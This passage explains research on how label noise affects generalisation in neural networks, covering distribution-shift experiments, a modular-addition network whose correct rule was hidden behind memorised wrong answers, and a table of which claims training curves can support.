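On familiar data, the random variations in the nuisance features partly cancel, so quadrupling the number of features only doubles their combined standard deviation, from 0.5 to 1. But the model trained on more data has learned a signal weight 2.5 times as large, so it is more accurate. The shifts don't cancel, because they all lower the total, so quadrupling the number of features quadruples their combined effect, from 0.5 to 2. The model trained on more data therefore misclassifies many more examples of the first class when the features shift.

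In a simulation by Sanyal and colleagues with one signal feature, 299 nuisance features and 20% of the training labels flipped, larger training sets raised accuracy on familiar data but lowered it on shifted data. Without label noise, larger training sets raised both. However, the researchers chose the direction of the shift after training, so that it opposed the model's weights. A natural change in the data would rarely be so unfavourable. When they turned the shift away from that direction, the two accuracies began to rise together again.

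Their experiments on images used shifts that were less artificial. In one, they fine-tuned about 400 networks to classify satellite photographs, after adding label noise with a probability of 0.5. In 90% of the training images, the region of the world was also a clue to the label. The shifted test set contained photographs from a later period.

Among networks that had fitted every noisy label, those with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on the later photographs. The two accuracies rose together among networks trained without label noise and, less strongly, among those that had not fully fitted the noisy labels because of early stopping, stronger regularisation or a smaller size. Removing the link between region and label while keeping the noise left the two accuracies almost unrelated. The reversal in this experiment therefore depended on both the wrong labels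 and the misleading link.

These comparisons show that the network with the best clean test accuracy can be the wrong choice if it will be used on different data. They are between networks, so they don't show that the two accuracies must move in opposite directions during a single run.

### A rule hidden behind memorised answers

A poor test curve can also be misleading. *Unveiling Memorization-Generalization Coexistence* trained networks on modular addition and found that they contained the correct rule even when their outputs were mostly wrong.

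The researchers found it by looking for waves in the weights. Each hidden unit has three lists of 113 weights, with one weight for every possible value of the first number, the second number and the answer. In a trained network, each list roughly follows a wave. Waves suit modular addition because they repeat, as the numbers do when they return to 0 after 112.

The calculation is simplest for a unit that squares its input. If the first number contributes cos A and the second cos B, the square of their sum contains

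2 × cos A × cos B = cos(A + B) + cos(A − B)

The term cos(A + B) depends only on the sum of the two numbers. If the unit's answer weights form a matching wave, this term raises the correct answer's score more than any other answer's. With enough units, the other terms cancel. The researchers mainly used ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. No exact solution of this kind is known for ReLU units, but their strongest waves were related in nearly the same way.

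The researchers then filtered each hidden unit in two steps:

1. Find the strongest frequency in the unit's answer weights.
2. Keep only that frequency in all three lists of weights, and remove the rest.

With 80% of the training answers wrong, the filtered network reached near-perfect test accuracy. A second network, built from the parts the filter removed, mainly reproduced the memorised wrong answers. The original network had therefore learned to add, but the parts that stored wrong answers outweighed the rule in its output.

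A simpler change pointed to the same conclusion. When the researchers replaced the ReLU units with squaring units after training, test accuracy stayed the same or improved, and the network matched fewer of the wrong answers.

The filter worked so well partly because the researchers already knew what a solution to modular addition looks like, and nobody has a similar filter for recognising cats. The researchers also tried a more general method, which sorted whole units into those that generalise and those that memorise. It improved test accuracy by less, because the rule and the memorised answers were spread across the same units. The hidden rule also doesn't help someone who needs correct answers from the unfiltered network, since the poor test curve accurately measures how well that network performs.

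Chou and colleagues trained new linear classifiers, known as linear probes, on a network's features. This method doesn't require knowing the rule in advance. They also used the probes, with related measures, on several tasks where test accuracy stays low for a long time and then jumps. On modular addition, they found that the features had been improving gradually before the jump. In an MNIST example from earlier research, an unusual training set-up had damaged the features early on, which made the network appear to generalise late. The test curves have the same shape in both cases, so they can't show which explanation is right.

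### Which claims need more than the curves

The table assumes that a developer has only the noisy training accuracy and clean test accuracy of one run.

| Claim | Do the curves support it? | Extra measurement needed |
|---|---|---|
| The model stays accurate on similar data despite these wrong labels | Yes, for the noise, schedule and training length of that run | Longer runs, and runs with other kinds and rates of noise |
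| The wrong labels did no harm | Not by themselves | The same training run with correct labels |
| The model's probabilities are reliable | No | How often predictions at each level of confidence are right, using clean labels |
| The model resists small hostile changes | No | Accuracy under a strong attack at each saved epoch |
| The model will work on data from another source | No | Accuracy on a correctly labelled sample from that source |
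| A model with low test accuracy has not learned the rule | No | A linear probe, or a filter based on the known form of the rule |
| A model with high test accuracy has learned the rule | No | Test cases in which likely shortcuts give the wrong answer |
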